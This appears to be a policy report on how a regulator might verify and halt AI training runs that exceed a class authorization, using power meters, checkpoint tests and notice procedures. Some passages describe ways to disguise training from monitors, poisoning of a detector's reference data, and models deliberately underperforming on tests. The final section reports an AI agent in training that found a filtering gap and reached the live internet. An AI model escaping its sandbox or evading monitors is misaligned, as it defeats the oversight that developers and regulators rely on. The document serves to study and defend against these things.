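A warning that sounds reliable can be wrong most of the time if the problem it detects is rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers carry out 400 class-authorized runs in a year and that 1% of these, or four runs, fall outside their class. The regulator screens the records of every run. The screen flags 80% of the out-of-class runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, it produces

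4 × 0.80 = 3.2 correct flags and 396 × 0.05 = 19.8 false ones.

The regulator gets about 23 flags, of which only about three are correct. The chance that a flagged run is out of class is

3.2 ÷ 23 ≈ 14%.

The screen examines 99 legitimate runs for every illegitimate one, so with a 5% error rate it wrongly flags about five runs for each one it flags correctly. A flagged run is therefore more likely to be legitimate than out of class, though an official might take the error rate to mean that it is 95% likely to be out of class.

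Now suppose that the regulator also investigates the customer behind each run. This check has the same accuracy, and its mistakes are independent of the screen's. Both methods flag 4 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 2.56 out-of-class runs and 396 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.99 legitimate ones. A run flagged by both therefore has a probability of

2.56 ÷ (2.56 + 0.99) ≈ 72%

of being out of class. If the customer check instead finds nothing wrong with a run that the screen has flagged, the probability falls from 14% to about 3%.

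However, a regulator that waited for both flags would catch only 64% of out-of-class runs instead of 80%. It would send about one needless notice a year instead of 20, but miss 0.64 more out-of-class runs on average. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed run does.

### A rule for deciding when to act

Let *p* be the probability that a run is out of class, C_F the cost of a needless notice, and C_M the cost of missing an out-of-class run. If the regulator sends a notice, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − *p*) × C_F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_M. A notice is justified when doing nothing would cost more:

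*p* × C_M > (1 − *p*) × C_F,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M).

If missing a case is 20 times as bad as sending a needless notice, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. A single flag is then enough, because it puts the probability at 14%. If missing a case is only three times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%, and the regulator needs both flags. A regulator that required "more likely than not" would treat a needless notice as being as bad as a missed case, which is hard to defend if the missed case could be a weapons model.

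The formula assumes that a notice prevents the harm. If the notice would arrive too late to prevent half of the expected harm, the regulator should halve C_M. Because an out-of-class run may turn out to be harmless, C_M has to be an average over all such runs, including those where the developer only declared the wrong field of use.

The threshold is sensitive to this average, as an example in dollars shows. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H100, a notice that stopped the 512-chip medical run for ten days would waste about $246,000 of chip time. Suppose one out-of-class run in a thousand causes $1 billion of damage, the amount the FRONTIER Act treats as catastrophic, and the others do no harm. C_M is then $1 million and the threshold is about 20%, so a single flag isn't enough. If every out-of-class run caused that much damage, the threshold would be about 0.025%.

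At a threshold of 0.025%, the regulator would not need a flag to review a run, because every run in the class already has a 1% chance of being out of class. Under the formula, the regulator should review all 400 runs once a missed case does more than 99 times as much harm as a needless notice. Lawmakers who believed the harms were that unequal should not have created the class authorization, or should have given it much narrower conditions.

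### When the numbers mislead

The jump from 14% to 72% depends on the two checks making mistakes independently, which they often won't. A small, new data centre might have untidy records and also serve obscure customers, so an innocent run there would tend to fail both checks. Suppose the customer check wrongly flags half of the innocent runs that the screen has already flagged, instead of 5%. Both checks then flag 9.9 innocent runs along with the same 2.56 out-of-class ones, and the probability is only about 21%. If the customer check always gave the same result as the screen, the probability would remain at 14%.

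The same problem arises when two agencies report one informant's story. Their reports contain a single piece of evidence, though they look like separate confirmations. Before relying on a second report, the regulator should find out where it came from.

An unknown base rate, meaning the share of runs that are out of class before anyone looks at the evidence, causes even more trouble. With the same two independent checks, the result changes as follows:

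| Share of runs out of class | Probability after one flag | Probability after two flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |

Nobody knows which row would be closest to the truth, because no regulator has yet granted class authorizations for AI training. Random audits would help but would take time. If four of the 400 runs were out of class, a regulator that thoroughly audited 100 runs at random would still have about a 31% chance of finding none of the four. The 80% and 5% figures are invented too, and the reliability of real signals may vary widely by type of evidence.

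For these reasons, writing a percentage into the law would be a mistake. Officials would have to make up the formula's inputs, and the result would look more objective than it was. The formula is more useful for testing a decision. An official who wanted to stop a run could be asked how common such cases are, how much harm a wrong decision would do, and whether the supporting reports share a source.

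### The case for a low trigger

The strongest reason to act on weak evidence is that a regulator can usually undo the effects of a review but may not be able to undo those of a dangerous model. If the regulator stops the medical run for a week and finds nothing wrong, the developer resumes from its last checkpoint and finishes a week late. But if the regulator lets the run finish and someone copies a model that designs poisons, nobody can reliably recover every copy.

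Early review also gives the regulator information. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for expanding the Entity List, since a licence requirement lets officials examine a transaction before it happens. If a training regulator needed strong evidence before it could review a run closely, it might never get that evidence, because the developer holds the code, the data and the customer contracts.

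However, a delayed developer may not only finish late but also lose its reserved chips, miss a contract or fall behind a competitor. A small company might abandon the project, much as BIS expected some exporters to give up a sale when they had reason for suspicion. Review is reversible only if the regulator decides quickly and is willing to grant a licence.

### The case for a high trigger

A low threshold for sending notices can make the class authorization nearly worthless. If the regulator sent a notice after every flag from the screen, each legitimate run would have a 5% chance of being called in. A company that does 20 legitimate runs a year would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one needless notice, assuming the mistakes are independent. It would have to plan for individual review anyway, with spare time in every schedule and lawyers ready to respond. If the regulator acted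 only when both independent checks flagged a run, the company's chance of a needless notice would fall to about 5% a year.

Needless reviews also take up inspectors' time. With 23 reviews and about three real cases, inspectors would spend most of their time on legitimate medical models, and a developer with something to hide might benefit from the backlog. C_F should include this burden, although it falls on the regulator and the public.

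The strength of each side's case depends largely on what a notice does. A 14% chance of a breach seems too low to justify stopping training for months, but ample to justify making the developer hand over its logs while training continues. A single threshold for both kinds of notice would be either too low for the first or too high for the second.

### Different evidence for different steps

A regulator could ask for information on suspicion, begin individual review on specific and articulable facts, and order a halt only on stronger evidence. US export controls already have a similar progression. In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security says exporters can normally rely on what a customer tells them, but must inquire if they see "red flags", or suspicious circumstances. The exporter needs a licence only if the facts amount to knowledge or some other rule requires one.

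The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has measures of increasing severity. Its Unverified List names parties without imposing a licence requirement, the Entity List imposes one, and a denial order takes away a party's export privileges. In 2008 some commenters wanted BIS to limit one of the Entity List examples to imminent and serious violations. BIS declined, noting that preventing an "imminent" violation was already part of the test for a temporary denial order. It therefore kept a lower standard for requiring a licence than for taking away export privileges.

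EU law gives less support to the idea that more severe measures need stronger evidence. Article 7 of the EU's export regulation lets an authority prohibit listed non-EU goods from passing through EU territory if they "are or may be intended" for a dangerous use. The authority may first require a licence, but the written test is the same. This gives officials more freedom to act quickly, but gives exporters less protection against a ban based on weak evidence.

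#### Testing the steps on the 400 runs

If the regulator responds to each of the 23 flags by demanding training logs and customer contracts, and these documents work as well as the independent customer check, they would clear about 19 of the runs. Each of the remaining four or so would have a 72% chance of being out of class, which is enough for a review and a halt at either threshold. The regulator would carry out about one needless review a year instead of 20. It would catch 2.6 of the four runs that are actually out of class, compared with 3.2 if it reviewed every flagged run.

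The middle step matters when the evidence is mixed. In the example with correlated mistakes, two flags gave a probability of 21%. If a needless review does a twentieth as much harm as a missed case, and a needless halt does a third as much, the threshold is 5% for a review and 25% for a halt. The regulator should therefore review the run but let training continue.

An information demand can impose so little burden that the regulator needs no suspicion to make it. If the burden of providing a one-page statement is 1/200 of the harm from a missed case, the threshold for asking is about 0.5%, below the 1% base rate. The regulator could then justify asking every developer, and making the statement a condition of the class would be simpler. More intrusive demands, such as for a copy of a checkpoint or the source code, should require suspicion.

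The steps also have a serious weakness, because an information demand warns the developer. A dishonest developer could then falsify its logs, move a checkpoint to another country or speed up the run, and its reply would be much weaker evidence than the independent check in the example. The regulator could reduce this problem by also seeking records from the data centre and the customer, preferably before contacting the developer.

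The regulator may also have little time. The 17-day medical run leaves room for a demand and a reply, but a 41-hour run may not. The cost formula suggests a shorter hold as a partial answer. Suppose a ten-day halt does a third as much harm as a missed case, which gives the 25% threshold. A two-day hold would do about a fifth as much harm as the halt, so its threshold would be about 6%. The regulator could then order the short hold on a single flag, provided it had a realistic chance of getting better evidence within two days.

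#### What to require for a review and a halt

For a review, "specific and articulable facts" is a good test because it makes the regulator explain its concern about the particular run. The regulator might point out that the data centre's records show twice the declared compute, or that the customer's director used to run a chemical weapons laboratory. A statement that medical runs of this size are often suspicious would not be enough, and neither would a risk score that nobody could explain. The test would sometimes prevent a review that the cost formula supports, since an unexplained score may still be accurate, but that seems acceptable because a developer can't rebut a score without knowing the reasons for it.

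To halt a training run, the law could require the regulator to have facts from at least two independent sources and reason to think that serious harm might occur before the review ends. If the regulator suspects that a developer will sell a finished medical model to a barred buyer, it can usually let training continue and block the sale. But if a checkpoint already gives working instructions for a nerve agent, anyone with access could misuse it immediately, and further training may make it more dangerous. The checkpoint's test results might then be the regulator's only source, so the law would need an exception to the two-source rule for dangerous capabilities that inspectors have confirmed by repeating the test themselves.

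## What evidence a regulator can have about a training run

The regulator's first evidence about a class-authorized run is the developer's declaration, which arrives by the first day and costs almost nothing to collect. It gives the planned FLOP, the number of chips, the field of use and perhaps the customer. The declaration doesn't prove any of this, but it commits the developer to figures that officials can later compare with meter readings, rental records and checkpoints. The regulator should therefore also ask for the expected utilisation (the share of the chips' peak speed the run will reach) and a schedule for saving checkpoints. Honest developers will get some of these figures wrong, because they have to estimate utilisation before training begins.

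### Meters that detect training

Most published tests of metering try to determine whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one (inference). Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built software that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the software to catch them. The software caught only 43–87% of training hidden by new disguises from an evader who had studied an earlier version.

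These results assume that the operator can't forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that preventing forgery would take tamper-resistant hardware, which they leave for others to build. A sensor outside the chip avoids the problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. They could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to their software. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the program updated the model's parameters.

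They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. Their software detected three of them at least 99% of the time without prior examples. The fourth mixed small updates into long stretches of inference, and the software detected it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for a dip in the recordings raised detection to at least 98%.

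A regulator could look for training with a single meter on a building's power supply, which would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. When thousands of chips train one model in step, their power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this signal and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods. With a full day of data, they detected 87% of the disguised runs. In a small-scale test, this disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. Nobody has yet confirmed these figures with measurements from a real data centre.

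All this work would help enforce a ban on training. Under a class authorization, training is legal, and the regulator needs to know whether a chip is doing the training that the developer declared. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that if a facility is allowed to do some training, their method would also detect the permitted run, without showing which run a signal came from or how large that run was. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as inference becomes more powerful and the two become harder to tell apart at the hardware level.

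*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) demonstrates a way to check whether a chip is doing its declared work. Kimpson recorded the current that one H200 drew during declared work and flagged anything that looked different, so the method needs no examples of forbidden work. In a test with 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, it detected every one, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the declared work was always inference or idling. Kimpson did not test whether the method can distinguish a declared medical training run from a second, undeclared one, which is probably harder.

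The method also depends on a reference recording that contains only declared work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with 340 short samples of such work. Adding 18 samples of training to them stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden run, and the monitor gave no alarm about the added samples. If a developer was already running a second job when inspectors recorded the medical run on its first day, that job would become part of the reference.

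### Measuring how much computation took place

Power readings are much weaker evidence of a run's size. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format and the values being multiplied, so the same amount of electricity could run a small computation or a much larger one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports tests on Nvidia A100 chips in which the most energy-intensive operations used 25 times as much energy as the least energy-intensive.

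They then calculated how much hidden computation a power reading could miss, as a share of the chip's full-speed capacity in the declared number format. An inspector who knew only the total energy and the declared format could miss hidden work equal to up to 116% of that capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. The 116% is a theoretical worst case, but they also built a working schedule that hid 41%. The worst case occurs when declared work fills 42% of capacity, close to the 40% assumed for the medical run.

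Inspectors could lower the bound to 0.34 by repeating the declared work on their own chips, but only if they know the original chips' clock speed, which no deployable method reveals. The bound falls to 0.059 if they can also assume that the hidden work resembles the AI computations in the tests and that the chip was never cold and idle.

Counting operations inside the chip would be more direct. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes on-chip meters that would do this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could certify that a model's training stayed below a given FLOP total without revealing the exact figure. Both are proposals, and although Petrie and colleagues expect some version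 to work, they say early ones may have to compromise on security.

### Customer records, code and data

If the developer rents its chips, the data centre already has records of who paid, how many chips they used and for how long. The regulator can get these records within hours, possibly without alerting the developer, and can use them as a second source because they come from a different company. But it can learn little from them about what the chips computed. A developer can also rent through a front company to keep its name off the account, or split a run between several providers so that each one sees only a small job.

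Cloud providers could run software like Rahman and Tajdari's on their own chips to label each customer's work. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to set a high alarm threshold, to avoid flagging legitimate customers, and regulators to set a low one. Legal pressure may reduce that difference. The law firm Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* suggests that BIS's May 2025 policy on AI training put cloud providers on notice about Chinese customers, so BIS may in some cases be able to treat a provider as having known of a violation. A training law could give providers a similar reason to look closely at their customers.

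Code and data can reveal a forbidden training method, or toxicity measurements in the files of a model meant to read chest scans. But inspectors need days to read a large codebase, and the developer can change the code after they leave. The files may also not show what the customer wants the model for.

Even generous access can leave experts uncertain. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that much of the internal evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to keep it from competitors. A training regulator may likewise have good evidence that it can't publish.

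### Tests of a half-trained model

A checkpoint lets inspectors test what a model can do without relying on the developer's claims. They can load a copy on their own machines and ask it for help making a nerve agent, or check whether a model trained on molecules can identify known poisons. Simple tests take hours, but inspectors need the developer to hand over the right file. A dangerous answer that experts confirm is strong evidence that the model has a dangerous capability. A harmless answer is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have asked badly or the developer may have trained the model to fail the tests. Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust to deliberate underperformance "a very difficult open problem".

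A mid-run checkpoint may also understate the finished model's capabilities for ordinary reasons. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of pre-training, and performance often improves noticeably then. They may also save their most specialised data until last. Reinforcement learning normally comes after pre-training, and in Lorica's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 it accounted for much of the difference in capability.

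Tasks with many steps add to the problem. Suppose a dangerous task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task in

0.90^20 ≈ 12%

of attempts. If further training raises the success rate per step to 98%, it completes 0.98^20 ≈ 67%. Inspectors could partly correct for this by scoring each step separately and by giving their own copy a short period of extra training before the test. They should not treat a harmless result on day 10 as clearance for the finished model.

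Testing whether a model could automate AI research is harder than testing it for weapons knowledge. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR rates a model by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes in about half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a human. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly exhausted METR's supply of hard tasks.

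METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. One asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scoring by expert staff is slow, which is a serious drawback if a run lasts 17 days.

A new model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would probably not solve all of these tasks. Inspectors are more likely to have difficulty when a developer retrains a powerful existing model, since the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows such retraining with up to 10^23 FLOP. They would then have to detect a modest gain in a model that already passes most of their tests.

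### Incident reports and whistleblowers

An incident report usually concerns a finished model, so it arrives too late for the run that produced it. Theft of a checkpoint is an exception, because it can happen during training and would matter immediately. A report on a finished model can still help the regulator review the developer's next run. If the developer's last medical model gave users working advice on poisons, the regulator has a specific reason to test a checkpoint of its successor early. A record with no incidents proves little if the developer writes its own reports.

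Employees may know about falsified logs, a second dataset or a customer's real plans, which a meter would not reveal. But they may come forward late or not at all, especially if the team is so small that the employer could guess who spoke. A financial reward might encourage them. In May 2025, according to Miller Chevalier, the US Justice Department extended its whistleblower awards to cover corporate sanctions offences and trade fraud.

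Whistleblowers can be mistaken or have a grudge, and nobody has measured how often they are right about AI training. A tip is most useful if it contains a detail that inspectors can check, such as the name of the folder that holds a second dataset.

### From scattered signs to red flags

Many of the red flags exporters must look out for mean little on their own. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven for sales of AI chips. They include a customer with almost no online presence, a residential delivery address for a large order, a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling for the chips, and a cloud provider that can't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

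The guidance then lists seven checks. BIS suggests looking up when the customer was founded and who owns it, and asking for a signed statement of the end use. It says the seller should also get a written statement from the data centre that it can run the equipment and that the customer is authorised to operate there, ideally confirmed by a site visit or an independent auditor. A customer's refusal to make such statements may be a red flag.

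BIS scrutinises data centres of 10 megawatts or more more closely because they could supply many chips for training. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts would power about 7,100 H100s. The medical developer's 512 chips would need only about 0.7 megawatts, so a regulator watching small runs under a pause would need a much lower threshold.

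Some of the flags apply to many innocent companies. One covers any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, which includes every AI company founded since then. This is acceptable if a flag leads only to questions. The list below is an illustration that no regulator has adopted. It gives an innocent explanation beside each sign because innocent companies can show these signs too.

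| Sign in a class-authorized run | What it could mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Metered computation is more than 20% above the expected figure | Undeclared work on the same chips | Better utilisation than the developer expected |
| The developer has reserved far more chip time than it needs | A larger run, or a second one | Spare time for failures |
| The customer is new to the field or won't name its owners | A front for a barred user | A start-up with private investors |
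| The training data include material the declared purpose doesn't need | A hidden purpose | A large dataset bought whole |
| Logs have gaps, or scheduled checkpoints are missing | Someone removed the records | A crash |
| The developer delays access to a checkpoint | A dangerous capability | Fear of losing trade secrets |

A regulator could publish the signs but not the exact figures, such as the 20%, because a dishonest developer that knew them could keep its undeclared work at 19%.

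### The medical run on day 10

Suppose the medical developer's run reaches its tenth day. At the declared 40% utilisation, its 512 chips should have performed about 1.75×10^23 FLOP, but the meter shows 2.6×10^23, or 49% more. At full speed, the chips could have performed

512 × 989×10^12 × 864,000 seconds ≈ 4.38×10^23 FLOP

in ten days. The reading would therefore make sense if utilisation were 59%, which is high but possible. It would also make sense if the developer had kept to 40% and used the same chips for another 8.5×10^22 FLOP of undeclared work. That is close to the draft treaty's cap on post-training, so it could be a substantial upgrade to an existing model.

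The regulator should first check how the meter measures FLOP. An estimate based on power use would prove almost nothing. The unexplained work is about 0.19 of the chips' capacity, and Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 from a power meter. They also found that the values being multiplied could change the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88, which is more than enough to explain a 49% difference without any extra work. The reading is useful only if it comes from trustworthy counters inside the chips, which have only been proposed.

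Even an accurate counter might include operations that the declaration left out. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. A training step normally consists of a forward pass and a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation. Repeating the forward pass raises the total from three units of work to four, a third more than the model requires. If the developer declared only the required operations, the meter's reading of 2.6×10^23 FLOP corresponds to a declared 1.95×10^23 FLOP, or a utilisation of about 45%.

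These explanations imply different amounts of progress on the declared run:

| Explanation | Share of training completed by day 10 | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| 59% utilisation | 87% | 1.5 |
| 45% utilisation with repeated calculations | 65% | 5.4 |
| 40% utilisation and undeclared work | 58% | 7.1 |

The regulator therefore needs to know how far training of the declared model has progressed, and it has to plan for the case in the first row, where training ends the next day. It could first check the data centre's scheduling records, which would show a second job unless the developer had hidden both in one program. It could then ask the developer for its training log and recent checkpoints. A dishonest developer would probably claim to be 87% finished, regardless of its actual progress.

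Inspectors could test that claim by repeating part of the run. O'Gara and colleagues describe "training transcripts", Yonadav Shavit's idea of saving snapshots of the model's parameters during training. Inspectors would start from one snapshot, train on the recorded data and check that the result closely matched the next snapshot. Repeating 1% of the run on the same 512 chips, with every other job stopped, would take about 2.8 hours at 59% utilisation and 4.1 hours at 40%. A developer can slow its program down for a test but can't exceed its real speed, so a time of 4.1 hours would show that the claim of 59% was false.

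A time of 2.8 hours would not fully clear the developer, because the developer might have slowed the declared run earlier to make room for other work. Inspectors would also have to repeat segments from several points in the run to confirm that the developer had completed 87% of it. If it had, the regulator could ask for a corrected declaration. If the model was only 58% trained and the developer could not account for the remaining 8.5×10^22 FLOP, the regulator would have specific facts to justify a review.

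### When the evidence is secret

None of these checks would show that the medical developer's customer works for a chemical weapons programme. Intelligence services might know this from an informant or an intercepted message. Scher and colleagues list state intelligence as one way to find hidden chips, but give no figures for its reliability. The intelligence may arrive long before a run begins or after it ends, and an informant may be lying or have outdated information.

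A regulator can most safely use secret intelligence to decide which runs to inspect. It could then base its notice on what the inspectors found, without mentioning the informant. Random audits would help to protect the informant. If the regulator audited 40 of 400 runs at random each year and another four because of intelligence, a developer under audit would have a 9% chance of being one of the four. Inspection works when the danger leaves traces in the code, the data or the model, so it would fail if a customer wanted an ordinary drug-discovery model and planned to misuse it later.

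In that case, the regulator could disclose its conclusion without the source, as BIS did in its warning about Huawei chips. Morrison Foerster says the warning "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry". The regulator could likewise use a notice to tell the medical developer that its customer supplies a weapons programme. An honest developer might then drop the customer voluntarily, though it would have little way to check whether the regulator was right.

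Intelligence reporting alone could reasonably justify a review if the official who signs the notice has read the underlying report and knows how the intelligence agency got the information. It would not meet the two-source test for a halt, but a hold of a day or two while inspectors look for a second source would be easier to defend.

Sharing intelligence with another government is harder, because the wording of a report alone may expose an informant. If China suspected the medical run in Texas, it could ask American officials to check a meter or test a checkpoint and share the result, without explaining why. It could also name five runs when it suspected only one, though this would lead to four needless inspections.

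The United States would worry that China was inventing suspicions to slow American companies or learn their secrets. The two governments could allow each other a fixed number of requests a year to have a training run checked without explaining why. Each would then have a reason to save its requests for runs that really worried it. American inspectors could carry out the checks in the United States to protect the developer's code. But if the inspectors found nothing and China still would not reveal its source, the American regulator would have little basis for a notice.

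## Writing the notice and handling a run already under way

A regulator with enough evidence for a review still has to write an order that the developer can follow. Officials would have to record the facts, get a signature, decide what the notice covers and what happens to the run in the meantime, serve the notice on the developer and perhaps the data centre, and open the review with a deadline. No law sets out these steps for AI training, but export rules and environmental permits offer precedents for most of them.

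### Recording the facts and getting a signature

The official should first record which listed risk applies and which facts point to it, with the source and time of each fact. This record can contain secret material, and the developer would get a shorter version. Finishing both versions before serving the notice keeps the regulator from inventing reasons afterwards.

US water pollution rules require much the same. Under CustomsMobile's *§ 124.52*, an official who decides that a polluter needs its own permit must notify the polluter in writing, give the reasons and enclose an application form. A training notice should include an application form too, because a developer that spends a day working out what to file loses almost 6% of a 17-day run.

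The US Army Corps of Engineers, which licenses construction in wetlands and waterways, warns permit holders that it may reopen their case. A class authorization for training runs could carry a similar warning. Under the form reproduced by CustomsMobile, the Corps may reconsider a permit if the holder breaks the permit's conditions or supplied false or incomplete information, or if significant new information emerges. The last ground would cover a dangerous capability that inspectors found in a checkpoint.

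Signing a notice should be quick, and a training law should set its deadlines in hours. BIS has two working days to confirm an oral notice in writing, which would be too long here. If officials telephoned the medical developer on a Friday evening, it might have nothing in writing until Tuesday evening, when the run would have advanced by another 23%. One senior official could sign for a review or a hold of up to two days, and a longer halt could require a second signature from a scientist who has examined the evidence. A committee would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would be hard to convene on a weekend.

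### What the notice covers

The Corps also issues regional permits, which allow a type of activity across an area. Under eCFR's *§ 325.7 Modification, suspension, or revocation of permits*, it may reconsider them for individual activities, categories of activities or geographic areas. A training regulator would similarly choose whether to reconsider permission for one run, one developer, one method or one cluster of chips.

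A notice should cover one run by default, because the evidence will usually concern only one. But it should define that run to include any training that starts from one of its checkpoints, on any chips. Otherwise the developer could stop the run, load its last checkpoint and continue under a new name.

A notice for a whole cluster makes sense if the fault is in shared equipment, such as tampered meters. It should also cover connected sites, or the developer could move the job to the building next door. The November 2026 rule on remote access has a usable definition of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster notes can include facilities joined only by digital links.

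If the concern is an unpublished technique that makes models far more capable than the class allows for, the notice could cover every run in which the developer uses that technique. Once several developers have the technique, the regulator should change the conditions of the class instead of sending each of them a notice. A notice covering all of a developer's runs needs evidence that applies to all of them, such as logs falsified by the same team.

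It is harder to decide which later runs the notice should cover. Suppose the regulator calls in the medical run because a checkpoint can design poisons. Fine-tuning that model would produce another dangerous one, so the notice should cover fine-tuning. The developer could also train a new model on the first one's answers, a technique called distillation, without touching a checkpoint, so a notice based on a dangerous capability should mention distillation expressly. If the only concern is undeclared computation, there is much less reason to cover these later runs. In either case, the extension to later runs should end when the review does. Otherwise, calling in a base model that a hundred hospitals had adapted could bring all of them into the review.

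The regulator must also decide how to treat contracts the developer has already signed. BIS's military end-use rule exempts transactions involving Venezuela if the parties signed the contract before 7 November 2014. This exemption is fair to companies that made a deal before a general rule existed, but it would be a poor model for a notice, since the contract with the customer may be the source of the danger.

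### What happens to the run during the review

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's in-transit rule, a shipment stops until the exporter has a licence. Two US environmental permit systems also let an official demand an individual permit from someone covered by a general one, and they handle the waiting period differently.

#### Sewage works and wetlands

Many US businesses and towns discharge waste water under a general permit. Under 40 CFR 122.28(b)(3), in a copy hosted by NOAA, the official in charge may require any of them to apply for an individual permit. EPA guidance (2020) allows this where an individual permit would be more appropriate, so the official doesn't have to find wrongdoing. The discharge can continue in the meantime, because the general permit covers it until the individual permit takes effect.

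The Army Corps has nationwide permits for work such as filling a small area of wetland. For some of these, the builder must notify the district engineer, the local Corps official, and then wait. The text of 33 CFR part 330 published by Lexaris gives the official 45 days, up from 30 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). If the builder hears nothing by then, it may presume that the project qualifies. The district engineer can still intervene later but must use the procedure in § 330.5 to modify, suspend or revoke the authorisation. If the authorisation is suspended, the builder has to stop work.

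The difference makes sense because a town can't turn off its sewers for several months, but a builder can stop work. A wetland is also hard to restore once it has been built on. A training run is like the wetland project in both respects, since the developer can usually save a checkpoint and stop within minutes, and copies of a finished model are hard to recover. A training regulator should therefore have the power to suspend a run, even if it often chooses not to use it.

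A less disruptive option is a waiting period like the Corps's. If developers had to file their declarations ten days before training began, the regulator could use that time for its checks without interrupting a run.

The Corps also has a rule for outside objections. Under § 330.4 (eCFR), if a state certifies a nationwide permit on water quality grounds and later tries to withdraw the certification, a senior Corps engineer reviews the state's reasons and considers whether they justify a suspension. A training regulator could review a foreign government's request in the same way and make the decision itself.

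#### Stopping, pausing and carrying on

An immediate stop is appropriate when a checkpoint has a confirmed dangerous capability or the developer seems to be moving files out of reach. The developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which averages three hours if it saves one every six hours. At $2 an hour per H100, the price assumed in the earlier cost examples, the loss is about $3,100. A sudden loss of power could also destroy evidence by erasing any trace of a hidden job from the chips' memory.

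Stopping at the next checkpoint avoids both problems and lets the medical run advance by at most 1.5%, but the developer controls the schedule and could postpone that checkpoint. An order to save a checkpoint and stop within an hour seems better than either, and would be a good default whenever the regulator wants training to halt.

Letting the run continue under monitoring is appropriate if something about it is unexplained but nothing yet looks dangerous. The notice could require the developer to give inspectors a copy of each checkpoint, keep other jobs off the chips and add no new data. But the medical run would complete another 41% of its training during a seven-day review, so it would finish before the decision if it was already more than 59% complete. The notice should therefore bar the run from passing a set point, such as 90% of the declared FLOP, without a licence.

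Monitoring also needs a rule for alarms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one that the company applies to its own training. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A regulator could adopt this rule with little downside, since the medical run advances by only 0.12% in half an hour. The monitoring itself is a larger burden, which OpenAI puts at about 20% of the computation used to run the models being monitored, although this figure is for agents with tools and may not apply to a model of molecules.

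The last option is to let training finish but ban the developer from using, copying or sharing the model until the review ends. This wastes no chip time and works well if the worry is a barred customer, but not if the model itself is the danger. Reviewers may also feel more pressure to approve a finished model. To refuse a licence for a working cancer model, they would have to tell hospitals that they can't have it, rather than just make the developer lose some chip time on a run that is 60% complete.

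### How OpenAI stops its own runs

OpenAI's recent pauses are some of the best evidence of what halting training involves in practice. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in one of its training runs found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot service, when it was supposed to be searching a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. In its safety case (the structured argument that the work was safe), OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. A regulator that found such a gap would have good reason to make its notice cover the whole cluster.

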